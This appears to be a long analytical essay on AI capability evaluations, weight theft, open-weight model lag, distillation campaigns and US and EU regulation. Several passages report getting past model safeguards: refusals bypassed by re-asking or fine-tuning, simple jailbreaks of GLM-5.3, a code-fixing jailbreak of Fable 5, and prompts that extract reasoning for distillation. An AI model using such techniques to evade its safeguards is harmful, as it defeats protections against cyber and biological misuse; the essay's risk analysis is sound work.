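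Anthropic tests the model both with and without safeguards, at different stages. To decide whether the model crosses a threshold, it tests Mythos 5.1, but many of the biology tests use an earlier version without refusal training, because refusals would lower the scores. It then considers the protections around the product and estimates the remaining risk. This order seems right, since safeguards can fail. For CB-1, Anthropic considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

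Reflection rates a danger as "Limited" if Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or add to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. Beam received that rating in all four areas Reflection assessed. However, several of the tests count refusals as wrong answers, so Beam's scores may understate what someone could do with it after removing its refusal training.

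Holding Beam back wouldn't stop an attacker who can download Kimi K3, which is a strong argument for judging a single release by a relative threshold. But small increases can add up over many releases. Suppose each new open-weight model raises novices' success rate by three percentage points over the best existing one, and every developer considers three points immaterial. After ten releases the rate is 30 points higher, and no developer has crossed its threshold. A relative threshold should therefore come with a fixed baseline too, such as what novices could do with the internet alone.

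### How long a result stays valid

If a model completes a task in a test before release, that result stays valid as long as its weights don't change, but a failure depends on the tools and budget used in the test. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings and left its weights unchanged. A finding that a model is not dangerous can therefore become invalid when somebody builds a better scaffold.

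Results can also be out of date before release if the developer keeps improving the model after the test. According to Epoch AI, some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but customers received a much stronger version. In AISI's tests, the newer version completed both simulated network attacks, including one that no model had finished before.

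One remedy is to leave a safety margin by adding protections before a model clearly reaches the threshold. In biology, Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities without being certain that they do, and it limits Mythos 5.1's help with some advanced biology although the model is below CB-2. It also chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cyber filters, accepting that this blocks some harmless work.

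A margin measured in test points can be smaller than it looks. Suppose a threshold is set at 50% success on a hacking test, and a model scores 30% with 10 million tokens. If each doubling of the budget adds four points, the model reaches 50% after five doublings, at 320 million tokens. At the prices used earlier, that raises the cost of a run from about $13 to about $420. If someone then publishes a scaffold that adds ten points, a run costing about $75 is enough to reach 50%. The gains might level off before then, but a developer can't assume so without testing. It would be better to state the margin as the money, time and skill an attacker would need to cross it.

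As another remedy, Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, GitHub and new research for better techniques, and retest their released models when one appears. This accounts for public improvements, but not for a criminal's private scaffold or a government's restricted data. Retesting is most useful for a hosted model, because its provider can respond to a bad result by tightening the filters.

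Automated tests are easy to repeat, but human trials are slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared the following February, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Retesting uplift also requires a new comparison group, because the free alternatives have improved too. It would make sense to run automated tests often and save human trials for when the automated scores rise sharply or a much better tool appears.

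The last remedy is forecasting. Goemans and colleagues think that it is most promising for inference gains, which follow fairly regular patterns, and that gains from better software or restricted assets are much harder to predict. They don't think forecasts are reliable enough yet to base major safety decisions on.

The record so far supports their caution. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Respondents predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. For hacking, extending the trend would have underestimated progress. AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons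 were doubling every eight months and cut that to 4.7 months in February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

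## Does control of the weights still matter?

The same weights can score very differently depending on the scaffold, the running budget and the safeguards, and a thief who copies the file still needs computers to run it on. Theft or publication of the weights may therefore matter less than it used to, though AI companies guard them on the assumption that whoever has the file has the capability.

### Ord's argument

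Toby Ord, who proposed the exchange rate between training and inference, made this case in his 2025 essay for Forethought. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models improve mainly because people spend more compute running them, while training compute stays about the same.
2. Running compute is expensive, and having the weights doesn't make it any cheaper.
3. Stolen or published weights are therefore worth less than they would be if the improvement came from training.

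In Ord's example, training stalls at about the level of GPT-4 while the compute spent on each task rises a hundredfold. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was already falling about fourfold a year, but would still have to pay for every run. If they used the model as widely as people use the leading ones, running it would cost far more than the theft had saved. Open-weight models lose value in the same way, because each user has to pay for longer runs on every task. When a developer instead improves a model by training it for longer, the developer pays once and every user benefits.

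In the essay, Ord predicted that more inference would lower the importance of weights. By October 2025 he was more cautious, and wrote in a technical report that it would "somewhat" lower their importance. He also made an exception for a thief who wants very good results on a few tasks, such as finding out how to make a chemical or biological weapon. More inference makes that danger worse, because a weaker model can reach the necessary level if someone pays for a long enough run.

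### What a thief would pay

Suppose a thief copies a model that cost $500 million to train and has one server that generates 500 tokens a second in total across all its runs. Both figures are invented. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of about $85 for a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. This list price includes any profit Anthropic makes, but a thief would probably run the model less efficiently, so the price is a rough estimate of the thief's running cost. As in the earlier price comparison, 2% of the tokens are output.

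| | Twenty attempts on one company's network | A service for a million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 billion in total | 10 million per customer per day |
| Running cost | $1,700 | $3.1 billion a year |
| Servers | One, for just under a day | About 4,600 |
| Saving from the theft, as a share of training plus first-year running costs | Nearly 100% | 14% |
| Running cost if each task needs 100 times the compute | $170,000 | $310 billion a year |

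Ord's argument works for the large service but not for the thief with one target. If each task needed 100 times as much compute, the stolen weights would save the service only 0.2% of its first-year costs. With the same increase, the thief would spend $170,000 on compute, which is still very little next to the cost of training a model, though the job would take the single server three months.

The thief with one target could have bought those twenty runs from the provider for the same $1,700, so stealing the weights saves them no money. They do gain a model with no account check, filters or monitoring. On the test that compared Anthropic's access tiers, removing the safeguards raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from zero to about 68%. A thief could expect a similar rate, perhaps after training away some refusals.

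Ord treats stealing weights as a way to avoid paying for training, but it also lets the thief avoid the provider's rules. The more a provider's filters block, the more valuable the weights are to the people affected. If so, the access tiers that companies introduced in 2026 made it more important to keep the weights secure.

A rival developer could also use stolen weights as the starting point for its own next model, much as Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. That would save the rival most of the $500 million, no matter how expensive the model was to run.

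### Inference gains end up in the weights

Ord assumes that developers use the extra compute to answer customers, but in both versions of the argument he also considers what happens if they use it for training instead. A model makes many long attempts at a maths or programming problem, a checker picks out the correct ones, and the developer trains the next model on them. The next model can then often solve similar problems in a short run. A thief who copies the new weights gets the benefit of the long runs without paying for them.

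AlphaGo Zero improved in this way, and Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on many runs of o1. Over the course of 2025, OpenAI's models came to need far fewer tokens on FrontierMath. Regular use of this method could explain the drop, but so could other improvements in training. So a long run may add a lot to what today's weights can do, but next year's weights will probably contain much of that gain.

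A larger token budget doesn't easily make up for worse weights. AISI gave every model the same limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the older Sonnet 4.5. AISI can't tell whether the open models lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan, and it didn't tune its setup to suit them.

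### What a thief still needs

Running a model for mass use takes expensive compute, but some attacks need very little. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. They gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A criminal needs only one such attack, which works on anyone who hasn't updated. The price of a given result has also been falling several-fold a year, so an attack that is too expensive now may soon be affordable.

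Someone who has the weights but few chips can rent more. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. Running them requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and one recommended setup has 64 or more. Few people own that much hardware, but cloud companies rent it out. Renting gives the cloud company a chance to notice a stolen model. If the weights are published, there is no theft to notice, and a customer can pay a company that already hosts the model.

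It is easy to use the same scaffold with different models. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that some DeepSeek customers use the company's models through Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, for less than a fifth of the cost, on a test of command-line work that ran every model in the same scaffold.

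Safeguards are the easiest obstacle to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make this tedious. Often an attacker doesn't need to train anything. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits AISI's experience with other open models.

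Ord's conclusion therefore seems right about a company that wants to serve a stolen model to millions of people, but mostly wrong about the thieves who worry governments, since they may need only a few good runs. A better reason to think theft matters less than it did is that a thief who waits a few months can often download a similar model.

### How many months?

Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI used its own general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch's index of hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from METR's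 data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

| What the measure covers | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
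| Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, best open model (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

A model's lag is smallest on the day of its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Raschka also notes that companies may have had private models at the same level earlier, in which case the true lag is longer.

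The measured lag also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers of open models may be training on material close to the public tests, deliberately or not. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind. The low end comes from short hacking tasks and the high end from long simulated attacks, but AISI has fewer long tests and is less confident in that comparison.

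A few months can be a big difference when models are improving fast. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every $D$ months, and open models are $L$ months behind, closed models can complete tasks

$$2^{L/D}$$

times as long. With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, that is 1.74 times as long. For hacking, a lag of six months and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months give about 2.4 times. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar judgement in words. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

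For the most dangerous skills, then, stealing weights gains a thief perhaps half a year. Anthropic wanted defenders to have roughly that head start when it restricted Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", naming GLM-5.3. Barry's figure of six to seven months suggests this may be slightly early, because counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But the Firefox attacks show that GLM-5.3 is already good enough to do harm.

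Open-weight models closed most of their gap with closed models in about a year and a half and have stayed a few months behind since. On a score that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined from four benchmarks, the open Llama-2-70B got 39.9 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 was at 94.1 and the closed GPT-4o at 95.5. The remaining lag doesn't seem to be closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

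### What open models cost and who uses them

AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on the hacking tasks that both models always solved. The gap was much wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. Closed models can also be cheap. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, about a fifth and a ninth of Fable 5.2's prices.

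These are prices for hosted versions. Most of the best open-weight models are too large for their users to run, so people usually reach them through a hosted service, as they do closed models. With open-weight models, though, users can choose the host, and the host can choose the safeguards. People who use only their own hardware are further behind. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one good graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year or less.

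How widely open models are used depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, Chinese companies' models produced 73% of tokens in the week to 3 December 2026 and American ones 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Many of the popular Chinese models there are open-weight. But American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter, and closed providers received 96% of spending on OpenRouter's models between May and September 2025. Developers who compare prices seem to use open models heavily, while ordinary consumers and the highest-spending customers do not.

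Some large American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen, which was fast, cheap and good enough. Other organisations told the newsletter that they couldn't use Chinese models because of their brand or compliance rules. They have more choice now that Amazon has published Ergo, although it trails the Chinese model Kimi by about three months.

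Control of the weights matters to these companies in a different way, because nobody can withdraw a model once a company has downloaded it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer on 12 June, a firm running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. AISI lists this reliability among the benefits of open weights, along with privacy and the freedom to adapt a model. But because downloaded copies can't be withdrawn, a developer who publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake.

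### Judging published weights by the worst case

A developer that hosts a model can judge it partly by what customers can get from the service. Once the weights are public, almost nobody who wants to do harm is limited to what the service allows. If the developer in the compression example published its weights, attackers would start from the model's 60% success rate without safeguards rather than the 2% rate through an ordinary account, and a group that trained the model further on software flaws might reach 75%.

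Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, build this into a set of rules for developers. Their November framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai itself. It asks developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, including by training them further. In the notation used earlier, this is

$$\max_{W',\,S,\,B} F(W',S,B,A,0,U),$$

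where $W'$ can be any weights the actor could make from the published ones, and $S$ and $B$ any software and running budget within their means.

The framework describes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users run the model as it is, with whatever jailbreaks they find online. Skilled developers can retrain it cheaply on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build good scaffolds. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. Tse and colleagues point out that these groups help each other. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so novices can get capabilities they could not have produced themselves.

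The developer attacks its own model before release to estimate the worst case. It might train the model to answer harmful questions, or edit the weights directly. Tse and colleagues say such tests give a tighter upper limit on what an attacker could do than ordinary questioning does. Strictly, they still give a lower limit, because a more skilled attacker might do better, so the developer needs to add a margin to the result. The model should also have search and other tools during the test, since an attacker would supply them.

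OpenAI ran worst-case tests before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that these tests led to the conclusion that releasing the model could add new biological risk. OpenAI released it anyway. A worst-case result doesn't by itself determine whether to release a model, because the developer also has to consider what attackers could already do with other models and how much good the release would do.

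Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers release green-zone models in full and keep red-zone models private. For yellow-zone models, they might give vetted researchers access first, or host the model while deciding whether to release the weights. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of the yellow-zone approach, since security partners tested it before Z.ai opened it more widely and then published the weights. The staged release gave defenders some time but did not change the model that attackers eventually downloaded, whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues found so easy to bypass. The framework implies that safety training is the only protection left after release.

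The framework is more lenient with closed models, which developers may assess as they intend to run them, with the filters on. This is reasonable as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. Anyone who stole them would in effect have an open-weight model that nobody had assessed as one. Developers of the strongest closed models should therefore also know the worst their models could do if the weights were stolen.

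### Distillation turns access back into weights

A rival can also get much of a model's ability without ever touching its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same replies. If $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the teacher's reply and $\phi$ the student's weights, training looks for the $\phi$ that maximises

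$$\sum_i \log P_\phi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Distillation trains a student model in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token, but on text that a better model wrote. The student's developer then has a file of weights it can run, change or publish. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is over distilling someone else's model.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). A later Anthropic report named at least seven companies, according to Infobae.

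| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July 2026 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they shouldn't be added together. Even at this scale, the exchanges may have been a cheap source of training text from one of the best models in the world. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the resulting 151 billion tokens would cost about $6 million at Fable 5.2's output price.

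The most valuable part of a reply is the reasoning behind it, because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning first, then trained several versions of Qwen on the results. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes how Moonshot allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. This would have given Moonshot realistic prompts as well as good replies.

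Better defences seem to have had some effect. Zhipu reportedly tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found its protections too hard to get through and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But a company doesn't need an account if it can buy a model's replies from someone else, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did.

### How much does a copy get?

A student model learns most about the kinds of task in its prompts. It can pick up ways of breaking down a programming problem or checking a proof, and these may carry over to new problems. It is less likely to learn rare facts that its prompts don't cover. It also doesn't get the teacher model's tools or restricted data, and a small student may not have the capacity to store everything the teacher learned.

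Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows how hard it is to separate copying from other causes. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the model's success but nowhere near all of it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and he attributes many of its gains to that size. He also expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and finds that it is slow and uses many tokens. A copy with those faults could match the original model's score and still be less useful or cost more to run. The longer lag on private benchmarks is consistent with this, though training on public test material would produce the same pattern without any distillation.

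Defenders of the accused companies reject the charges entirely. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. The second point is true but doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Tian's former employer is also among the companies Anthropic later accused. Anthropic has an interest too, since it competes with these companies and has taken its case to Congress. The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic itself.

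Even if the counts are right, they don't measure how much distillation helped. Mowshowitz observes that Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If copying Claude had given Moonshot a sudden advantage, K3 should be above that trend. But copying may be what keeps Chinese models on the trend while American companies spend more on computing. Chinese models generally lagged American ones by about as long in May 2026 as in late 2025, even though the reported copying grew enormously. American models were also improving quickly, however, and the lag might have grown without distillation.

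There may be a better test in 2027 of whether distillation is the main reason the lag is so short. If Fable 5.2's defences against distillation hold and other American companies match them, models that depend heavily on copying should fall further behind that year. If the lag stays at three or four months despite these defences, distillation was probably never the main reason.

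## What the law controls: training runs, weights or access

A government that wants to limit what people do with an AI model has to tie the limit to something it can check. The European Union and some US states used the size of the training run, and a US rule of January 2025 also used the weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to control who could use a hosted model at all, and in November it turned to controlling who may rent the chips.

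### Training-compute thresholds

A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will take before it starts. For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. With 20 trillion tokens it takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and crosses the line.

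The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category. The Commission can add a smaller model to the category, and may consider the model's tools and number of users in deciding. The Act can therefore apply to a modest model with an excellent scaffold, but only if the Commission identifies it.

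The Act counts computing that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data. It therefore counts the computing a developer uses for millions of long practice runs if the developer trains its next model on the results, but not the same amount of computing a customer uses to run the finished model.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, and reserves many of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works in much the same way. A company that builds a powerful scaffold around someone else's model hasn't trained a model itself, so it can fall outside both laws however capable its product is.

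### Three gaps and a partial answer

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper at the ICML conference, argues that rules based on training leave three gaps:

1. A developer can keep its training run below the threshold and make up the difference with inference compute. At Ord's exchange rate, running the $9 \times 10^{24}$ model in the example with ten times the usual inference would make it perform like one trained with about $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, over four times the EU's line.
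2. A safety test with a fixed running budget says little about what the model can do with a larger one.
3. Auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they can see isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

The third gap is real but has little to do with where a law sets its threshold, because an auditor would have the same trouble with a model of any size. The paper proposes testing models at several inference budgets and keeping records of their reasoning in regulated uses. The tests would narrow the second gap but not the first, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to run them.

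The paper also claims that existing frameworks don't address these gaps, which is too harsh on the EU. Under the Commission's 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, testers should adjust inference compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools so that they don't underestimate a model. They must get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, and test it with the tools that customers are likely to connect. They also need enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. A company may have to update its safety report if it later gives the model more tools or more inference compute. Goemans and colleagues note that the code also requires monitoring after release.

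But the code doesn't specify a number of tokens. One company could decide that a realistic attacker would use 10 million tokens on a task and another could decide on 100 million, and both could believe they had complied. Models solved some of AISI's hacking tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so the two companies might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Is training compute still a useful first filter?

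A MIRI analysis from August 2026 defends thresholds with data on benchmark scores, training compute and token use. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and the benefit of extra tokens eventually leveled off in every half-year period. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300.

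The analysis gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match Ord's exchange rate almost exactly, but that looks like a slip. The larger figure, 1.6 million, is about 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so extra inference was a better substitute for training on this test than the analysis suggests.

The paper's comparison of two open models that OpenAI released on the same day is more convincing than its other comparisons, in which the models with more training compute are often also newer. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every reasoning setting. It gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. On the hard problems that worry regulators most, extra inference seems to be a poor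 substitute for training.

The analysis defends thresholds from MIRI's proposed treaty, not the ones in force. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval above $10^{22}$. A threshold for banning training runs has to predict danger well, because a mistake stops a harmless model from being built. The EU's threshold can be much rougher, because it mostly decides which developers have to run tests and report on them, and a false alarm means some extra paperwork for a rich company.

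Training compute still seems reasonable as a first filter, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of what a model can do. Closing the first gap by lowering the threshold would bring in many more developers. To catch every model that could match a $10^{25}$ FLOP model by using 100 times the usual inference, the EU would have to set the threshold at about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at Ord's rate. The Commission's power to add particular models looks like the better tool, though somebody has to watch for those models.

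### The rule on weights and its slow end

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most US export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to anyone in any foreign country. The rule covered closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, so the size of the training run determined which weights needed a licence.

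BIS reasoned that a model's basic design is often public or easy to work out, while a new set of weights costs a lot to train. It worried about theft and diversion even when the weights went to an ally. But it expected American companies to need copies of the weights abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it planned to allow those copies under strict security.

The rule did not restrict published weights. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a file once it is public. The rule also did not restrict foreigners' use of a closed model through a hosted service, since the weights stayed where they were.

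Accounts of when this rule ended differ by almost two years because they mix up an announcement, a decision not to enforce the rule, and its formal repeal.

| Date | What happened | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule took effect | Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it | Still on the books |
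| 26 February 2026 | BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of it for White House review | Still on the books |
| 13 March 2026 | BIS withdrew that final rule | Still on the books |
| 15 November 2026 | BIS released an interim rule that formally rescinds it | Ends when the interim rule is published in the Federal Register |

The May 2025 instruction (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025) came two days before companies would have had to comply. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports the failed attempt in early 2026. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* still listed the rule as not formally rescinded. Even the November rule had not been published in the Federal Register by 18 November, when WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) appeared.

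Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rule's rescission to May 2025, when Commerce announced it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) incorrectly says President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on his return to office.

The confusion had practical effects. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors in November 2025 whether the press release itself counted as a rule. The firm's lawyers also describe companies making their own risk-based decisions about whether to comply. When Commerce wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, the only listed control on model weights was one it had promised not to enforce.

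### Does a foreigner who prompts a model receive an export?

Suppose the programmer at the compression firm is a Canadian working in Toronto. They paste source code into a hosted model, and a server in the United States sends back a description of a flaw. Has the provider exported anything?

In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) wrote that renting out computing power is not subject to the export rules, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people who use a program on a remote server without downloading it.

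Both opinions have qualifications that matter for AI. Under the 2009 opinion, a provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. A provider counts as knowing this if it is aware that it is highly probable. The 2014 opinion found no export of software but said there "may be export of technology".

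The order of 12 June 2026 treated access very differently, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in any country, including the United States. Commerce issued it to Anthropic as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

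Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. Checking passports at login wouldn't have been enough. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that people also reach a model through other companies' products, internal tools and automated agents. If the compression firm had built Fable into its program, a foreign employee could have used the model through that program without an Anthropic account.

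The government's concern was a jailbreak. A researcher at Amazon had found it, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to Reddie. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. The letter contained no specific details.

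On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the exemption did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, the listed customers could get Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. That makes sense only if Commerce trusted those customers more than it trusted the filters.

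Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after sending it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the withdrawal covered both exports to other countries and use by foreigners inside the United States. In return, according to Sobhan, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

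### The case for and against a "release"

If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, US law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To apply this rule to a chatbot, the Commerce Department would have to show that the model is a controlled item and that answering a prompt releases it.

The letter was weak on the first point. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls this the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify one. It cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and another to prevent military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including China and Russia.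 The second power fits a fear of foreign hackers, but it hardly explains a ban on a Canadian.

The question of whether a reply "releases" the model could apply to any hosted AI service. The argument that it doesn't is that the programmer in Toronto receives a few paragraphs of text and never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access. For a release to occur, the user has to actually learn some technology.

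Commerce could reply that distillation, about which Anthropic itself has complained to Congress, turns access into something close to possession.

*Harvard Law Review* answers by comparing a chatbot's replies to object code, the nearly unreadable form a computer produces from the readable source code that programmers write. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to something like the source. That possibility doesn't make object code a release, so the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's reply one.

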